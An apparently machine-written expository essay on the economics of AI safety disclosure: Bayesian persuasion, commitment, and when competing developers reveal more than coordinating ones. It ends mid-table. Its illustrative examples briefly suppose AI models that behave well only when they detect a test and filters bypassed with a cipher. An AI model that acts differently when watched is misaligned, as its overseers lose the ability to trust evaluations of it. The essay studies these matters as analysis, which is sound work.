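# Disclosure of safety findings by two competing AI developers: the game theory of coordinated and uncoordinated disclosure

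## What game do two developers play when they decide what to disclose?

AI developers test their models for dangerous behaviour. They may find that a model gives a novice usable help with a poison, or gets around the limits its operators set. A regulator weighing a release depends on what the developer chooses to disclose, as do customers and the public. With two developers, this choice is a game in the economist's sense, because each developer's best decision depends on what the other does. A finding at one company can also change what people believe about the other company's model.

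Economists have studied disclosure since the early 1980s, mostly with sellers, lobbyists, prosecutors and drug firms in mind. Much of the recent work is called information design, which means choosing who learns what in order to influence what they do. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) unifies a large body of research on communication in games under this term. The theorems concern senders of information in general, so each one applies to AI developers only to the extent that its assumptions hold for them.

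### Players, states and signals

The simplest version has two players, a sender who controls information and a receiver who acts on it. Here the sender is a developer. The receiver can be a regulator, a customer or the public, but the easiest case to think about is a regulator who must approve or reject a model. The regulator cares about the state of the world but does not know it. In the simplest case, the state is either that the model is safe or that it is unsafe. Somebody has to define "safe" before the game can start, and the theory does not specify how.

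The game makes the demanding assumption that both players begin with the same probability that the model is safe, called the common prior. Kamenica, Kim and Zapechelnyuk (2021) consider it implausible that individual voters or consumers would form a common prior and process news as perfect statisticians. The assumption is more plausible for a regulator with technical staff than for customers or the public.

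A signal, which economists also call an experiment, is a test or reporting rule that gives each result with a known probability in each state. The term refers to the whole rule, not just the message it produces. Suppose a test passes 99% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones, and the regulator's prior, the initial probability that the model is safe, is 0.3. Using Bayes' rule, the regulator updates this to a posterior of about 0.81 after a pass and below 0.005 after a fail. Weighted by how often each result occurs, the two posteriors average 0.3, the same as the prior. An honest test can spread people's beliefs around the prior, but it can't make them more optimistic on average.

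Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* that this averaging rule is the only limit Bayes' rule imposes, so for any distribution of posteriors whose mean equals the prior, some signal produces it. A developer choosing a test is therefore choosing a distribution of posteriors, which is a much easier problem.

One signal is more informative than another if someone who held its results could reproduce the other's by adding noise. For example, randomly relabeling some of a perfect test's fails as passes makes it less informative. The statistician David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s that a signal is more informative in this sense exactly when every decision-maker, whatever her aims, does at least as well with it as with the other. This ranking, called the Blackwell order, leaves many pairs of signals unranked. One test might never pass an unsafe model but fail half the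 safe ones, while another never fails a safe model but passes half the unsafe ones. A regulator looking for proof of safety needs the first test, a regulator looking for proof of danger needs the second, and neither test is more informative. Two disclosure arrangements can therefore be impossible to rank by how much they disclose.

### One developer and one regulator

Kamenica and Gentzkow open with a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. The same numbers work for a developer and a regulator. The model is safe with prior probability 0.3. The regulator scores 1 for approving a safe model or rejecting an unsafe one, and 0 otherwise. It therefore approves if its posterior probability that the model is safe is at least 0.5, assuming it approves when indifferent. The developer scores 1 if the regulator approves and 0 otherwise, whether or not the model is safe.

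If the developer runs no test, the regulator stays at 0.3 and rejects. If the developer runs a perfect test, the regulator approves exactly the safe models, 30% of the time. The developer can do better with a test of a particular weakness, one that always passes a safe model and passes an unsafe model with probability 3/7. The overall chance of a pass is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

Half of the models that pass are safe, so after a pass the posterior probability that the model is safe is exactly 0.5, and the regulator approves. After a fail, that probability is zero. The regulator approves 60% of the time even though it knows that 70% of such models are unsafe and that the developer designed the test to win approval.

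No other test does better. The regulator approves only when its posterior is at least 0.5, and the averaging rule requires its posteriors to average 0.3. If it approves with probability *q*, then 0.5 × *q* cannot exceed 0.3, so *q* cannot exceed 0.6. The best test reaches this limit because a rejection leaves the regulator certain that the model is unsafe and an approval leaves its posterior at exactly 0.5.

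The regulator gains nothing from the developer's test, even though the test is informative in the Blackwell sense. Without a test, the regulator rejects everything and is right 70% of the time. With the test, it is right about every fail (40% of cases) and half of the passes (30% of cases), for the same total of 70%. This happens because the developer designs the test so that a pass leaves the regulator indifferent between approving and rejecting.

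A developer can pass unsafe models at a rate of 3/7 without deliberately randomizing its results. Suppose an unsafe model has one of seven equally likely kinds of flaw, and the developer's tests cover four of them. An unsafe model then passes with probability 3/7. Every reported result is true and every test may be excellent, but the developer persuades its audience by choosing which flaws to test for.

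By the same reasoning, for any prior *p* below the approval threshold *t*, the developer obtains approval with probability *p*/*t*. A regulator that could commit to demanding a posterior of 0.9 would cut approvals to one in three and the pass rate of unsafe models to 1 in 21, and it would decide correctly about 97% of the time. But at a posterior of 0.6 it would prefer to approve, so the stricter standard works only if something binds the regulator to it.

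The approve-or-reject case is also special because the developer's payoff is a step function of the regulator's belief, jumping from 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the best payoff a sender can achieve is the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve lying on or above the payoff graph. Here that curve runs straight from the origin to the top of the step, so its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6. If the payoff graph is itself concave, as when a developer's sales respond strongly to a little trust and weakly to more, the developer does best by revealing nothing. If it is convex, with the largest gains close to certainty, the developer does best by revealing everything. The best disclosure policy therefore depends largely on how customers and regulators reward trust, which is an empirical question.

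### Commitment

Everything above depends on the order of events, which Kamenica (2019) sets out in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*. The sender chooses a signal, and the receiver sees which one. Chance then determines the state and the signal's result, and the receiver observes the result and acts. Economists call this game Bayesian persuasion. Its distinguishing feature is commitment, which means that the developer chooses the test before knowing the result and cannot hide or change the result afterwards. Without commitment the example no longer works, because a developer whose model had just failed would like to announce a pass, and if it could, the receiver would learn nothing from a pass.

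Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that the assumption is strong and list settings that come close to it. American law obliges prosecutors to hand over evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling patients. Tobacco companies commission outside studies whose results they would find hard to suppress. Sometimes the receiver watches the test, as when a software maker hands out a limited trial version.

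For an AI developer, the nearest equivalents are a test protocol published before the first run and an outside evaluator. The protocol commits the developer only if it fixes the questions, the number of attempts and what counts as a failure. The evaluator does so only if its contract prevents the developer from vetoing publication. A developer that reads a draft of the results and then decides whether to release them has committed to very little.

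Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a sender who sees the result privately and can withhold it but not falsify it, while the receiver knows which test was run. The possible outcomes are the same as under full commitment. A regulator who knows that a test was run can treat a missing result as a bad one.

Secret additional tests cause more trouble. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2025) studies a sender who commits to one public test, may then run more in private, and publishes only the private results it likes. Private tests change nothing in the approve-or-reject example, because the developer of an approved model has nothing more to gain and a failed model is certainly unsafe. They matter when the regulator has a middle option. Suppose a ban is worth 0 to the developer, a restricted release 2 and a full release 3. The regulator allows a restricted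 release if it believes the model is safe with probability at least 1/3, and a full release if that probability is at least 2/3. At a prior of 0.3, the developer's ideal public test leaves the regulator's belief at 1/3 with probability 0.9, for an expected payoff of 1.8. But at 1/3 the developer is tempted to run a decisive test in private and publish it only if the model proves safe. A regulator that suspects this will treat silence as bad news, which lowers its belief below 1/3 and leads it to ban the model.

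Dai and colleagues prove that in cases like this one the sender gets less than its commitment payoff, by a definite margin, whenever the receiver thinks the sender could have any of sufficiently many different capacities for extra testing. In their game, the sender can avoid this shortfall if everyone knows how many extra tests it can run, because it can then run exactly that many and publish them all to prove that it has hidden nothing. That condition looks hard to meet for AI developers, whose in-house tests can be easy to repeat and invisible from outside. A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee disclosure either. Dai and colleagues cite a count of 4,209 clinical trials with results due to the American drug regulator in 2018 and 2019, of which 40.9% reported within the one-year deadline.

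Two older games involve no commitment. In cheap talk, the sender can make any claim without penalty, and nobody can check it. A developer who wants approval in every state will say "safe" in every state, so the regulator will ignore the claim and withhold approval. In verifiable disclosure, the sender already holds evidence and can publish or withhold it but cannot falsify it. If the regulator knows that the developer has proof of whether its model is safe, a developer with a safe model will show the proof, and the regulator can infer that a developer who stays silent has an unsafe one. With the example's numbers, the games compare as follows.

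| Game | What binds the developer | Chance of approval | Share of right decisions by the regulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap talk | Nothing | 0% | 70% |
| Verifiable disclosure | It may stay silent but cannot falsify | 30% | 100% |
| Bayesian persuasion | It fixes the test in advance and the result comes out | 60% | 70% |

Commitment thus increases the information conveyed when claims can't be verified and reduces it when they can. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) tests all of these cases in the laboratory with a single game. The sender announces a reporting rule, learns the state, and can then privately revise the rule, but the original rule still applies with a probability set by the experimenters. Raising that probability, which strengthens commitment, made messages more informative when senders could lie and less informative when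 they could only conceal, as the theory predicts.

The sizes of the effects did not match the theory, though. Under full commitment, senders should convey the same amount of information in both treatments, but they conveyed more when they could not lie. Fréchette and colleagues trace much of the gap to a group of senders who behaved as if they had no power to commit. A company with lawyers and repeated dealings with its regulator may exploit commitment better than these laboratory subjects did. Still, the result is a reason to expect that a simple ban on false safety claims would do some good even where theory predicts no effect.

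### The second developer

Now suppose developers A and B each have a model. The state of the world describes both models, so it has four possible values: both are safe, only A's is safe, only B's is safe, or neither is safe. The common prior assigns a probability to each value, and a signal may concern one model or both.

This lets the game distinguish findings about one model from findings about a hazard both developers share, which the one-developer game cannot do. Suppose A discovers that its own content filter lets through requests written in a simple cipher. Publishing this harms A, but not B if B built its filter differently. Now suppose A discovers that a training method both companies use teaches models to behave well only when they detect a test. Publishing this lowers the regulator's opinion of both models, and A may regret or welcome the harm to B, depending on how the two compete.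 Many real findings will fall between these cases, such as a trick that breaks A's model and might work on B's, but that nobody has yet tried there.

Uncoordinated disclosure means that each developer chooses what to reveal for its own benefit, taking the other's choice as given. The outcome is an equilibrium when neither would gain by changing its signal alone. Coordinated disclosure means that the two choose jointly. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, call the result collusive when no other joint choice would make one sender better off without making another worse off. The definition does not specify how the senders reach that result, which could be by bargaining or by maximising a weighted sum of their payoffs. In computer security, "coordinated disclosure" instead means reporting a vulnerability privately to the vendor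 and holding back publication until a fix is ready.

Disclosure is coordinated when the two developers decide jointly, even if they agree to publish nothing. The timing of publication proves little, since two developers may publish on the same day without coordinating if each fears being second.

In the two-developer game, either developer can add to what the regulator knows, but neither can remove what the other has revealed. If A publishes the problem with the training method, B can supply further evidence but cannot undo the disclosure. Had the two coordinated, they could have kept the problem quiet. Competition can nevertheless raise or lower disclosure, depending on which signals are available to each developer.

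Gentzkow and Kamenica say their results require that signals cost nothing and that every sender can choose any signal, including one whose errors are correlated in any way with those of the other senders. Senders must also start with no private information, and the receiver must be able to take in every signal without effort, so that nobody can hide a rival's finding among useless reports. Each of these conditions fits two AI developers poorly. Thorough testing takes money and skilled people. A can inspect the inner workings of its own model but usually has only a customer's access to B's. Both developers will have learned things in training before any formal test begins. A small agency facing several long technical reports may well miss an important finding.

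### Three kinds of correlation

People tend to use the word "correlation" for several relationships between what A knows and what B knows. These relationships have different causes and affect the game differently.

Risks are correlated when the two developers' models tend to be safe or unsafe together. Suppose both developers trained on the same scraped text, and that text contains detailed instructions for making a nerve agent. If A's model can recite them, B's probably can too, so a regulator can learn about B's model from a test of A's. Suppose also that each model is safe with probability 0.3. If the risks are independent, proof that A's model is safe leaves the probability that B's is safe at 0.3. If instead both are safe with probability 0.2 and exactly one is safe with probability 0.2 (split evenly between them), proof that A's is safe raises that probability to 2/3, and proof that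 A's is unsafe lowers it to 1/7.

Correlated test errors arise from the tests themselves, which tend to be wrong in the same cases for both developers, for example because both teams wrote their dangerous prompts only in English and both models misbehave only in other languages. Suppose, as an extension of the earlier test battery example, that both models have a single hazard or neither does, that the hazard is again absent with probability 0.3, and that it takes one of seven equally likely forms if present. Each developer's battery covers four forms, so each misses a present hazard with probability 3/7, but the value of a second pass depends on how the batteries' misses are related. If B covers the same four forms as A, the regulator's probability that the hazard is absent stays at 0.5 after the second pass. If B's misses are independent of A's, both batteries miss a present hazard with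 probability 9/49, and two passes raise the regulator's probability to 0.7. If B covers the three forms that A left out, plus one more, at least one battery will detect the hazard if it is present, so two passes prove that it is absent.

The error rates of two tests do not determine what the tests reveal together, because that also depends on how their errors overlap. Gentzkow and Kamenica therefore include the source of the noise in their definition of a signal, as a random number that every sender's test can draw on. A regulator that receives two safety reports, each with a stated error rate, cannot tell how much the second report should change its view until it knows how the errors overlap.

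Discovery is correlated when one developer having a finding makes it more likely that the other has it too. Suppose an academic team finds a way to make chatbots reveal private data from their training text, and sends its write-up to both developers on the same morning. Beforehand, each might have had a 40% chance of finding the method, independently of the other. Afterwards, A can be nearly sure that B knows, which changes what A can expect to achieve by withholding evidence it already holds.

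Any of these correlations can occur without the others. Two models can share a flaw that only A has noticed, so the developers share a risk but not the discovery. An outside researcher can tell both developers about a bug that exists only in A's model, which gives them the same finding without a shared risk. Two teams that bought the same faulty test kit will make the same mistakes even if their models have nothing in common.

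## Does coordination reveal more than competition, or less?

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition can reduce what the public learns, and gives the exact condition on the tests each sender can run under which it cannot. Two AI developers who can examine only their own models do not meet this condition. The result qualifies the view, long held by lawyers and political thinkers, that rivals bring out more of the truth than partners do. That view underlies free-speech law, limits on media ownership and the adversarial trial.

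### Two firms that can reveal only their own quality

Gentzkow and Kamenica's example has two drug companies, but it also applies to developers A and B if each customer wants a model for a particular job. Each model is safe for a given customer's job with probability 0.2, independently across customers and models. Half of the customers are committed, meaning they always use whichever model looks more likely to be safe for their job. The other half are cautious and use that model only if they think it is safe with probability above 0.5. Each developer either stays silent or publishes tests that let every customer work out whether its model is safe for their job. Each developer's payoff is the share of all customers who use its model.

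If both developers stay silent, their models look equally good, at 0.2. The committed customers split evenly and the cautious ones buy nothing, so each developer gets half of 0.5, or 0.25.

If only A discloses, a fifth of the customers learn that A's model is safe for them. All of them choose it, whether committed or cautious, which gives A 0.20. The other four-fifths learn that A's model is unsafe for their job. The committed half of this group goes to B, whose model still has a 0.2 chance of being safe, so B gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

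If both disclose, the committed customers again split evenly, for 0.25 each. A cautious customer buys if at least one model is safe for the job, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Cautious customers therefore add 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 to total sales, or 0.09 for each developer, for a total payoff of 0.34 each. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B stays silent | B discloses |
| --- | --- | --- |
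| A stays silent | .25, .25 | .40, .20 |
| A discloses | .20, .40 | .34, .34 |

A does better by staying silent, whether B is silent (0.25 against 0.20) or discloses (0.40 against 0.34). In both cases, A would lose 0.15 of the market in committed customers by disclosing and win back only 0.10 or 0.09 in cautious ones. B faces the same payoffs, so both stay silent and get 0.25, although both would get 0.34 if both disclosed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than they could be. Two developers who decided jointly would disclose everything. Their customers would gain too, since a committed customer would end up with a safe model 36% of the time instead of 20%.

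The result depends on the mix of customers. If the other numbers stay the same, silence is each developer's best choice in every case only when cautious customers make up less than 60% of the market. Above 62.5%, disclosure is the best choice in every case, and the competing developers reveal everything without any agreement. A government might bring about disclosure by barring its agencies from using models without published test results, which would move customers from the committed group to the cautious one.

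Disclosure also changes if each developer can publish tests of either model, even though the developers' interests stay the same. If both are silent, A would gain by revealing the quality of B's model, because A's share would rise from .25 to .40. B would then do better to reveal the quality of A's model, which would give B a share of .34 instead of .20. Customers therefore learn about both models.

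### Blackwell-connected settings

Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise from this contrast. In their model, any number of senders choose signals at the same time and everybody sees the results. An outcome is the distribution of posterior beliefs that the signals produce together. Each sender cares about the outcome but not about who contributed what to it.

A setting is Blackwell-connected if, whatever the others are revealing, each sender alone can move the public to any more informative outcome that the senders could jointly produce. To put this in symbols, let π be any choice of signals by all the senders, let σ be any choice by everyone except sender *i*, and let ⟨·⟩ be the distribution of posteriors that a set of signals produces. The setting is Blackwell-connected if, for every *i*, π and σ such that ⟨π⟩ is at least as informative as ⟨σ⟩, sender *i* has a signal *s* with

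⟨σ ∪ *s*⟩ = ⟨π⟩.

The drug companies fail this test when each can reveal only its own drug's quality. If both are silent, firm 1 cannot create a situation where the public knows about drug 2 but not drug 1.

Several natural settings satisfy the condition. In one, each developer chooses how many independent runs of a given test to publish, with no upper limit, so only the total number of runs matters. In another, each developer may publish any selection of facts from a common stock.

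A setting can fail because one sender cannot produce as much information alone as all of them can together. A cap on the number of runs each developer may publish has this effect. If each can publish at most ten, the two together can publish twenty, but neither can do so alone.

Gaps in the available signals can also cause a failure. Suppose each developer must publish either no runs or at least two. Each can still publish three runs alone. But if B has published two and A wants the public to see exactly three, A would have to publish a single run, which the rule forbids. Gentzkow and Kamenica therefore warn that a setting may fail even if every sender could reveal everything. Each sender must also be able to add exactly the missing amount to what the others have revealed.

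### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem is that a setting is Blackwell-connected if and only if, whatever the senders' preferences, the coordinated outcome can never be more informative than an uncoordinated equilibrium. The coordinated outcome is the one that maximises the sum of the senders' payoffs, but the theorem would also hold with a weighted sum or a bargaining rule. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that this outcome is unique, which is true except in knife-edge cases.

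In slides on the article, Gentzkow and Kamenica explain the idea with a game in which each player picks a whole number, zero or higher, and each player's payoff depends only on the total. Suppose A picks 2 and B picks 1, for a total of 3, while the total that maximises their combined payoff is 5. At least one of them must prefer 5 to 3, because their combined payoff is higher at 5. That player can reach 5 alone by adding 2 to its own number, so the original choices were not an equilibrium. The same reasoning rules out every total below the joint optimum, but not totals above it, because neither player can subtract what the other has added.

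The proof for disclosure has the same steps. Suppose the setting is Blackwell-connected and the coordinated outcome is more informative than some equilibrium. The coordinated outcome has the highest combined payoff, so at least one developer, say A, prefers it to the equilibrium. B's signal alone is no more informative than the equilibrium, so it is less informative than the coordinated outcome. Because the setting is Blackwell-connected, A has a signal that, added to B's, produces exactly the coordinated outcome. A would gain by switching to it, which contradicts the assumption that the two were in equilibrium.

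For the other direction, suppose the setting is not Blackwell-connected. Then for some developer, again say A, there is a disclosure by B and a more informative outcome *R* that the two could produce jointly but that A cannot reach by adding to B's disclosure. To construct a case where coordination reveals more, let B be indifferent between all outcomes, and let A get 1 from *R*, 0 if the public sees only B's disclosure, and −1 from anything else. Acting jointly, the two choose *R*. Acting alone, A stays silent, because it cannot reach *R* and no other addition would give it more than 0. B has no reason to change either, so B's disclosure by itself is an equilibrium, and it is less informative than *R*.

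These preferences are artificial. A real developer's payoffs come from what customers and regulators do with the information, and the proof allows some preferences that no behaviour by customers or regulators would generate. Gentzkow and Kamenica leave open whether a weaker condition would be enough for payoffs that do arise this way. The question makes little difference for developers who can reveal only their own quality, since the drug example gets the same result with ordinary buyers.

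The theorem rules out a coordinated outcome that is more informative than an equilibrium, but the Blackwell order may not rank the two. A regulator who mainly needs proof of danger could then be better off under coordination, even in a Blackwell-connected setting. Gentzkow and Kamenica can guarantee that every equilibrium is at least as informative as the coordinated outcome only if every pair of feasible outcomes can also be ranked. Outcomes could instead be ranked by how well they serve one particular regulator. The proof still works if each developer can move, alone, to any feasible outcome that this regulator would prefer, but that is a strong requirement.

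A weaker condition is enough if each developer either never loses or never gains when the public learns more. Each developer then only needs to be able to produce, alone, a signal at least as informative as any the two could produce together, and gaps in the available signals don't matter. Many developers will not have such simple preferences, though. The developer in the approve-or-reject example does best with a carefully weakened test, so it wants the regulator to know something but not everything.

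Other models give similar results. For instance, *Value of Information in Games with Multiple Strategic Information Providers* (2023) measures an outcome by the uncertainty that remains about several quantities at once. It shows that, in this setting, collaboration among senders cannot be more informative than the set of competitive equilibria.

### What the theorem assumes

Like Gentzkow and Kamenica's 2016 results, the theorem assumes that senders start with no private information. If they had some, the public would learn something from the choice of signal itself. If a developer declined to run a cheap and well-known test of whether its model helps with biological weapons, people might conclude that it already knew the answer. The theorem also assumes that test results are public, as in Bayesian persuasion.

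The model assumes that signals cost nothing, which favours competition. Suppose a test costs 3 to run and its publication is worth 2 to each developer. Neither would pay for it alone, but together they would spend 3 to gain 4. Coordination then reveals more, even though either developer could have run the test. The model can treat a very expensive test as unavailable, but if the test is unavailable to only one developer, the setting may no longer be Blackwell-connected.

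Finally, the senders choose simultaneously and without randomising. If they move in turn, a developer may hold back a finding it would like people to know, because it expects its rival to respond with something worse. *Collective Sampling* (2023) studies senders who gather evidence over time and finds that, for any equilibrium of that game, the game with simultaneous choices has a more informative one. Developers publish reports throughout the year and can read each other's before deciding what to add, so the game played over time is probably closer to their situation.

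### Cases in which competition reveals less

Gentzkow and Kamenica analyze three more cases in which competing firms may reveal too little. Each case has a different cause, and two firms that wanted to reveal more would need a different kind of agreement in each.

In one case, each firm can produce only limited evidence. Firm G sells food that contains genetically modified organisms (GMOs) and firm N sells food that does not. Each can investigate whether GMOs are safe and publish an estimate, choosing its precision from 0 up to a maximum *H*. Precision is the inverse of the estimate's variance, and the precisions of independent estimates add up. When customers doubt that GMOs are safe, G loses many of them and a few switch to N. Precise evidence therefore helps G more than it hurts N.

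If there is no limit on precision, G settles the question alone and coordination makes no difference. If each firm's precision is capped at a finite *H*, G investigates as thoroughly as it can and N does nothing, so total precision is *H*. If they coordinated, both would investigate and total precision would be 2*H*. G would like to pay N to investigate, but firms in the model cannot make such a contract. In an AI version, developer A uses a training method whose safety is uncertain, and developer B does not. A would publish all the evidence it could gather, and B would have no reason to add its own, even if B's researchers were well placed to resolve the remaining doubt.

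Competing firms can also reveal too little when they all want exactly the same outcome. Suppose there are two relevant facts, and every firm would rather the public knew both than neither, and neither than only one. If each firm can publish both facts, at least one will, so full disclosure is the only equilibrium. If each firm can publish only one, mutual silence is an equilibrium, because a firm that published alone would bring about the outcome they all like least. For example, A may know of an attack that works on both companies' models while B knows the fix. News of the attack alone would alarm customers, and news of the fix alone would make them speculate about the problem.

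This case is much easier to fix than the other two-firm examples. Publishing both facts is also an equilibrium, so the firms only need to agree to do it, and neither would then want to back out. The drug companies would need an enforceable agreement, because each would gain by breaking it. Firm N would also need compensation, since it loses when the evidence improves.

In the remaining case, which is about speed, two media firms cover a breaking story. Each firm's reporters are good with probability 1/4. A fast report repeats information that is already public. A thorough report adds the firm's own investigation, which takes one period if its reporters are good and two if they are not. Customers later buy from whichever firm they think has the better reporters. A firm's payoff is 4 times its expected share of these customers, plus λ times the precision of the information the two firms together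 publish about the story. The weight λ measures how much the firm cares about informing the public and may differ between firms.

If both firms make the same choice, each expects half the customers, which is worth 2. If A is fast and B is thorough, B's delay shows whether its reporters are good, and three times out of four they are not. Customers then prefer A, whose reporters still have a 1/4 chance of being good. A therefore expects three-quarters of the customers, worth 3, and B expects a quarter, worth 1. Public information contributes a precision of 1, and each investigation adds 1 more. These are A's payoffs, with A's own value of λ:

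| | B is fast | B is thorough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is fast | 2 + λ | 3 + 2λ |
| A is thorough | 1 + 2λ | 2 + 3λ |

Whatever B does, A loses 1 in customers by being thorough and gains λ from better public information. A is therefore thorough if its λ is above 1 and fast if it is below. When both firms' λs are below 1, both are fast and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When only one firm's λ is above 1, only that firm is thorough. If the firms chose jointly, both would be thorough as long as either cared about the public at all, because customers who leave one firm go to the other and combined sales stay the same.

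Gentzkow and Kamenica then ask what would make the competing firms more informative. One remedy is an embargo on publication until the slowest thorough report would be ready. Delay then reveals nothing about the firms, so a firm loses no customers by being thorough. But a firm with λ = 0 still has no reason to investigate, and the outcome can still be less informative than the coordinated one. If each firm can also publish both investigations, the setting becomes Blackwell-connected and the theorem applies.

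AI developers face a similar choice in deciding how long to test a model before reporting on it. A long delay may suggest a weak safety team or a model with problems. A regulator could reduce this suspicion by setting a common date for safety reports. If the media example carries over, a common date would help only with developers that already place some value on informing the public, and a developer that placed no value on it would keep repeating what everyone knows. Closing the rest of the gap would require giving each developer access to the other's evidence and the right to publish it.

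### Can AI developers meet the condition?

Developers who can examine only their own models are in the same position as the drug companies, so the theorem does not guarantee that competition will reveal at least as much as coordination. Whether coordination would reveal more depends on the developers' preferences, which in turn depend on how customers and regulators respond to evidence.

*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) lists three studies that model particular markets and find that competition increases disclosure, and two that find it reduces disclosure. Competition can also increase disclosure when senders can reveal only their own quality. In work by Boleslavsky and Cotton that *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) summarises, each sender promotes its own project, and the senders disclose more when the receiver can choose only one project than when it can choose both.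 Competition for a single contract may therefore encourage two developers to disclose their findings, while competition for customers who will buy something anyway encourages them to withhold findings.

A rival's reports can also change what the first sender reports. In *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (2026), senders must report truthfully and choose only when to report. A second sender with the opposite preference can add its own reports, but these also let the first sender report favourable states even more often.

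Developers might meet the condition if each could run the full range of tests on both models, but this would require extensive access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to show four outside evaluators checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, and to let them talk with its engineers. OpenAI's own researchers work with these resources, so a rival would need something comparable to learn as much about OpenAI's models as OpenAI can.

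Rivals have discussed sharing much less. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, published in September 2026, reports that the two companies came close to agreeing to test each other's models. Under the proposed terms, described in Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*, each company would use the other's commercial models through an API, the interface customers' software uses to send requests to a model, and would keep none of the other's data. This access leaves out models still in development and everything a tester can learn only from inside the company. iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reported that even for their 2025 cross-tests, the two had to grant each other special access to versions with fewer safeguards.

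Access also depends on the rival's permission. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to reverse engineer its models or use them to build a competing product, and in 2025 the company cut off OpenAI's access for an alleged breach. According to TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy*, Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. The theorem requires A to be free to publish whatever it finds about B, including what B would most like to hide. A developer that could lose its access might hesitate to publish such findings.

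How closely two developers meet the condition may therefore depend on the hazard. Staff at either company can search both companies' released models for prompts that bypass the safeguards. If the public cared only about such hazards, the setting might be close to Blackwell-connected, and there would be little reason to expect coordination to reveal more. The condition is harder to meet when a model misbehaves only during training, because the rival never observes that training.

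An outside tester could give both developers access to the same tests. In a version of the drug example, each company can pay a third party to run clinical trials, and every additional group of patients provides independent evidence about both drugs. This setting is Blackwell-connected, and Gentzkow and Kamenica conclude that a joint venture between the companies could not leave patients better informed, whatever the pattern of demand. If each company can run trials only on its own drug, a joint venture would leave patients better informed under some patterns of demand. The AI counterpart would be an evaluator that had inside access to both developers' models, ran any test either developer ordered, and published the result. OpenAI's agreements with its four evaluators provide the inside access for one company, but they would also have to let a competitor choose some of the tests.

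## What is disclosed in equilibrium when each developer can test both models?

Two developers who can each run any test on either model will reveal everything if they compete for the same licence. If they both want approval for a technology they share, they may reveal no more than they would if they agreed on what to disclose. Both results follow from the 2016 article by Gentzkow and Kamenica, which assumes this kind of access and gives a rule for finding every equilibrium.

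Gentzkow and Kamenica call the set of all possible tests, with errors correlated in any way, a rich signal space. The correlation lets A design a test that adds information only after particular results of B's test. Suppose the regulator believes a model is safe with probability 0.6 if it passes B's test and 0.2 if it fails. A wants to reveal whether the model is safe after a fail but keep the regulator's belief at 0.6 after a pass. It can do so with a decisive follow-up test that reports a result only when the model has failed B's test. If the errors of the two tests had to be independent, A's test would also report results after a pass and move the regulator's belief away from 0.6.

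Whatever B reveals, A can choose tests that add to it and produce any more informative outcome. This makes a rich signal space Blackwell-connected, so coordination cannot reveal more than competition does.

Gentzkow and Kamenica suggest one way the assumption could hold in practice. Here, an outside laboratory would run a fixed set of tests on both models and give both developers the complete results. Each developer would then publish whatever summary it likes, and the summaries could be correlated in any way because both draw on the same results. The assumption fails if each developer's results contain their own noise, as they would if each developer sampled its own answers from models that respond differently from run to run.

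### The concave-closure rule

Let *v*ᵢ(μ) be developer *i*'s expected payoff when the regulator's belief is μ. Its concave closure *V*ᵢ is the lowest concave curve on or above *v*ᵢ, which gave the best payoff in the one-developer game. With two or more developers, Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that an outcome is an equilibrium if and only if

*v*ᵢ(μ) = *V*ᵢ(μ)

for every developer *i* and every posterior μ that the outcome produces. (The posteriors must also average to the prior, as always.)

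The condition is necessary because A would otherwise run another test. If A's payoff lies below its concave closure at some posterior, then some further test, run only when the regulator reaches that posterior, would raise A's expected payoff. A can make a test depend on the posterior in this way, so the original outcome was not an equilibrium.

Conversely, any outcome that satisfies the condition can be sustained in equilibrium if both developers publish the same test, with the same errors. A developer can't reduce what the regulator learns by withdrawing its copy, because the other copy remains, and it doesn't gain by publishing more, because its payoff already equals its concave closure at every posterior. The errors must be identical because a second test with independent errors would add information.

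The rule is easy to use because one can examine each developer's payoff separately. For each developer, one lists the beliefs at which the payoff equals its concave closure, then keeps only the beliefs that appear on every list. The beliefs 0 and 1 are always on every list because a regulator who is certain has nothing left to learn. Full disclosure is therefore always an equilibrium with at least two developers, even if all of them would prefer the regulator to learn nothing.

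Gentzkow and Kamenica show that, as in the one-developer game, letting developers withhold but not falsify their results does not change the outcomes if the regulator knows which tests were run.

### One licence, two developers

Now suppose the regulator licenses exactly one of the two models, whichever it thinks is more likely to be safer. Let μ be the probability the regulator assigns to A's model being the safer one, with a prior of 0.3. Each developer gets 1 if it wins the licence and 0 otherwise.

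A's payoff is the same step function as in the one-developer example, so it equals its concave closure at a belief of 0 and at every belief above 0.5. B's payoff is the mirror image, so it equals its closure at every belief below 0.5 and at 1. Both payoffs equal their closures only at 0 and 1, however the regulator breaks a tie at 0.5, so the developers reveal everything.

At any other belief, the developer that is about to lose has a reason to disclose more. If the regulator's belief is 0.6, B is certain to lose the licence. B could publish a test that moves the belief to just below 0.5 about 80% of the time and to 1 otherwise, which would give it about an 80% chance of winning. If the belief is 0.3, A is losing, and it could win almost 60% of the time by publishing a test that moves the belief to either 0 or just above 0.5.

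Gentzkow and Kamenica get the same numbers when they add a defence attorney, who plays B's role, to the example of the prosecutor and the judge. The table shows how much the regulator gains from having both developers.

| Who can disclose | Regulator's posteriors | A wins | Regulator picks the safer model |
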